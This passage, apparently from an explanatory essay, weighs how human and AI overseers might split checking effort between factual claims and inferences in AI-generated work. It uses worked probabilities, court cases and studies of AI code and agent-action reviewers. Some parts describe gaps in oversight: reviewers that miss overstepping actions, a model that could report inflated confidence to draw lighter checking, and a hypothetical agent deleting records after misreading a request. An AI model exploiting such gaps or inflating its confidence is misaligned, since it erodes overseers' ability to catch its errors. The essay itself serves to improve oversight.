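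Factories have long used a simpler version. Baudin (2017) describes a threshold that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is the rule above, simplified to p > c/H by assuming perfect inspection and no false alarms. If all the parts are alike, the factory should inspect all of them or none. Sampling makes sense when inspecting one part gives information about the rest. For example, if the first page of a memo has three wrong numbers, there is good reason to check the second page.

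*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives a related formula for an AI system that reviews computer code. The reviewer should report a possible bug if the chance that it is real, times the cost saved by catching it, exceeds the cost of having a person verify it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. This formula applies once the reviewer has found a possible bug, while the rule above is for deciding whether to look.

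American law has a version of this approach that doesn't use algebra. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man lost his disability benefits after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He argued that the government owed him a hearing before ending them. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and what hearings would cost. It ruled against him, partly because these decisions usually depend on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve.

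The case also shows how hard it is to estimate p. The two sides cited reversal rates for the agency's decisions, ranging from 58.6% of decisions appealed at one stage to 3.3% overall. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so the higher rate is weak evidence about a typical decision. A company that estimated its model's error rate from users' complaints would have the same problem.

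### A memo with thirteen statements

Suppose the speed-camera memo grows to ten factual claims and three inferences. Each factual claim is 98% likely to be right and each inference 95%. The errors are unrelated, and the recommendation is sound only if all thirteen statements are right. These numbers and the success rates of the checks below are invented.

There is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten factual claims are correct, and about an 86% chance (0.95³) that all three inferences are. Multiplying these gives a 70% chance that the whole memo is correct.

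If checking a factual claim corrects 90% of errors, each checked claim becomes 99.8% likely to be right. Checking all ten claims raises the chance that the whole memo is right to 84%. Inferences are harder to judge, so suppose checking one corrects only half of errors, which makes it 97.5% likely to be right. Checking all three inferences instead of the claims raises the memo's chance of being right to 76%.

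An official who can check either all the facts or all the inferences, but not both, should therefore check the facts. But the ten fact checks add 14 points, or 1.4 each, while the three inference checks add 5.7 points, or 1.9 each. If all checks take equal time, an official with time for only three should check the inferences. With time for ten, checking the three inferences and seven of the facts gives 86%, compared with 84% for checking all the facts.

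But checks rarely take the same amount of time. The second column below gives the results if a fact check takes 2 minutes and an inference check takes 10.

| Rule | Chance the memo is right after three checks of equal length | Chance after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| Facts first | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Equal checking | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| Best value | 75.7% | 84.0% |

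(For equal checking, the official picks three statements at random in the first case and gives each kind ten minutes in the second.)

Facts first is the worst rule in one column and ties for the best in the other, although the model makes the same errors in both. Its ranking changes when an inference check takes about 1.4 times as long as a fact check. No other rule can beat best value here, because the official knows all the numbers. With bad estimates, best value could do worse than any of the others.

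### Changing the numbers

The ten factual claims might not fail independently. If the model copied all ten from one table, they are all wrong if it used the table for the wrong town and all right otherwise. If the chance of that mistake is 2%, the memo has an 84% chance of being right before any checks. Checking one number adds 1.5 percentage points, and checking the other nine adds at most 0.2 more. Three inference checks add 6.8 points, so an overseer using facts first would waste nearly all their effort.

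The arithmetic is similar if only one fact matters to the decision. Nine of the claims might describe the make of the cameras and the dates of council meetings. An error in those would be embarrassing but wouldn't change whether the town should buy more cameras.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies this idea to questions about medical images. A model writes 16 answers to a question, and the system finds claims that some answers assert and others deny. It then checks the claims that seem most likely to change which answer it picks, relative to the effort of checking them. In an idealized case, six yes-or-no claims give 64 possible answers. Checking the six claims individually is enough to identify the right answer, while checking whole answers one by one takes 60 tries to have more than a 95% chance of success.

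Zhang and colleagues found that their system helped when the checks were reliable and relevant to the choice between answers, but in 18–39% of the questions, depending on the test, none of the 16 answers was right. The method also gives no reason to check a claim that every leading answer shares, since the result couldn't change the choice. An official deciding whether to act at all might need to check that claim, because all the answers could be wrong about it.

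Fast search makes the order of checks less important. If an AI system can look up all ten numbers in seconds, and catches errors as well as the official does, the official can spend the whole 20 minutes on two of the inferences. That raises the memo's chance of being right from 84.0% to 88.5%. An official who checks reasoning first would spend the time the same way, but this is safe only if the AI system also looks up the numbers.

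Suppose the official can't follow the inferences, perhaps because they rest on unfamiliar statistics, and would correct only 5% of errors in them. Each inference check then adds less than 0.2 points, so the official should check facts. But even if every fact is right, the memo has only an 86% chance of being right. After running out of useful checks, the official might do better to pay a statistician or try cameras at one more site before buying ten.

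False alarms can wipe out the benefit of checking. Suppose that whenever the official wrongly rejects a sound inference, the replacement is wrong. With a 5% error rate and a check that fixes half of errors, the official breaks even if they wrongly reject 2.6% of sound inferences, or about one in 38. For factual claims, the break-even rate is about one in 54. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study seem to have been near their break-even point. They were right about as often as the answers they checked, so they must have rejected roughly as many right answers as wrong ones.

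### Whether the labels still help

If an overseer knew all six numbers for every statement, the labels "factual claim" and "inference" wouldn't help decide how much to check each one, because a factual claim and an inference with the same numbers deserve the same effort. The labels can help only in estimating numbers that the overseer doesn't know.

They are a poor guide to p, because which kind of statement fails more often depends on the task, as the errors in *GRACE* showed. They are a better guide to how long a statement takes to check, but there are exceptions in both directions. The 25% in the camera memo takes seconds to check, while a claim that none of 10,000 documents mentions a crack could take weeks. Asking "Could I settle this in a minute?" would sort both correctly.

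An overseer might also use the labels to decide when to trust a model's confidence. Routing by confidence worked in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where the AI rater's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, but it hardly helped on Xu and colleagues' wider range of tasks. This comparison is weak because the studies used different models, and Xu and colleagues used the model's own confidence rating rather than agreement between repeated runs.

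The best argument for the labels is that people can use them. A new employee can follow the instruction "open the source for every number", and a manager can later check whether the employee did. A hurried overseer who uses best value can justify skipping almost any check by guessing a low value for p, and nobody can easily prove the guess unreasonable. A model that benefits from light checking could also supply a misleadingly high confidence score.

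Courts have to make the same compromise. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Mathews* that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Under *Lakeridge*, the standard of review depends on whether the work is mainly factual or mainly legal, which is simpler to judge than how much a second look would add in every case. But simple rules can harm people whose cases are unusual. The *Mathews* majority reasoned that people on disability benefits generally have less urgent needs than people on welfare. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

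The labels also help an overseer choose a tool, such as a record for checking a number or a proof checker for a deduction. This is a strong reason to keep the distinction, but it doesn't determine how much effort to put into each check. An organization could reasonably require, by default, a source check for every number and an independent attempt to reach the main conclusion, and let overseers make exceptions if they record why.

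### People and AI systems as overseers

A statement can be worth checking with an AI system but not with a person, because the AI's time costs much less. In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, an AI code reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computing that another model had used to write the code. Finding a fault often takes less work than producing something without one. But the tests included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so they couldn't measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer would miss. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less computing.

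When checking takes this little effort, false alarms become the main problem. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. In the version that programmers use, they accepted missing some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many. So an AI overseer can check nearly every factual claim and inference, but should report only a few of the possible errors it finds to a person.

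Which doubts to pass on to people depends on what people are good at, and that doesn't correspond to the distinction between facts and inferences. When Xu and colleagues tested how well people and GPT-5-mini detect suspicious behavior, people were better at noticing manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the model was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Both kinds of detection require inference from what the overseer can see.

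Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into parts, nearly nine on average, and sending people only the parts on which the model was least confident. On small sets of hard questions, accuracy rose by 10 points for web searches and 25 points for long passages. People handled only 0.5% of the parts for long passages, so their work can hardly account for that gain. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell by 42 points.

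The method did not improve the detection of deception. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, the model divided it into questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the AI was being deceptive. All four rules have this weakness, because they divide effort among the statements on a list. Someone has to look for what is missing from the list, such as the earlier years' crash counts, before dividing up the checking.

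### Low-stakes answers and irreversible actions

The stakes can matter more than whether a statement is a fact or an inference. In the thirteen-statement memo, suppose staff time costs $1 a minute, a fact check takes 2 minutes and an inference check takes 10. If a wrong memo would cost the town less than about $150, no check is worth the time. If it would cost more than about $450, all thirteen checks are worth it. Between those figures, the official should check the facts and accept the inferences. Both thresholds would be far lower if a cheap AI overseer did the checking.

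A mistake that someone can undo does less harm, because H then includes only what it takes to correct it. This was part of the reasoning in *Mathews*, since Eldridge would have received full back pay if he had eventually won. Brennan's description of the family's situation shows the weakness of that argument, because back pay arrives too late to prevent a foreclosure. A decision can therefore be formally reversible and still do permanent damage.

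Some AI companies already divide oversight by stakes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little damage. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A separate AI reviewer considered the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

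Under the older system, a person would have had to approve all 720. Trębacz and colleagues report that tired users approved commands they didn't fully understand, and some turned off the restrictions entirely. But the AI reviewer missed about one in ten test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by deleting something permanently, and it can't detect harm inside the sandbox.

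Users seem to move toward selective checking on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer steps individually but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting works only if they notice the problem in time. For irreversible actions, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends fixed points where a person must give approval, along with regular audits of whether that oversight still works.

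At such a point, the overseer usually has to check both kinds of statement. Suppose an agent is about to delete the town's old crash records on the grounds that a backup exists and the official asked it to tidy the folder. The existence of the backup is a factual claim, which the overseer can check in a minute. The agent has inferred that "tidy the folder" meant deleting those records, and the overseer can check that by asking the official. If there is no backup, the deleted records can't be recovered, and if the agent misread the request, it will have deleted files the official wanted to keep.
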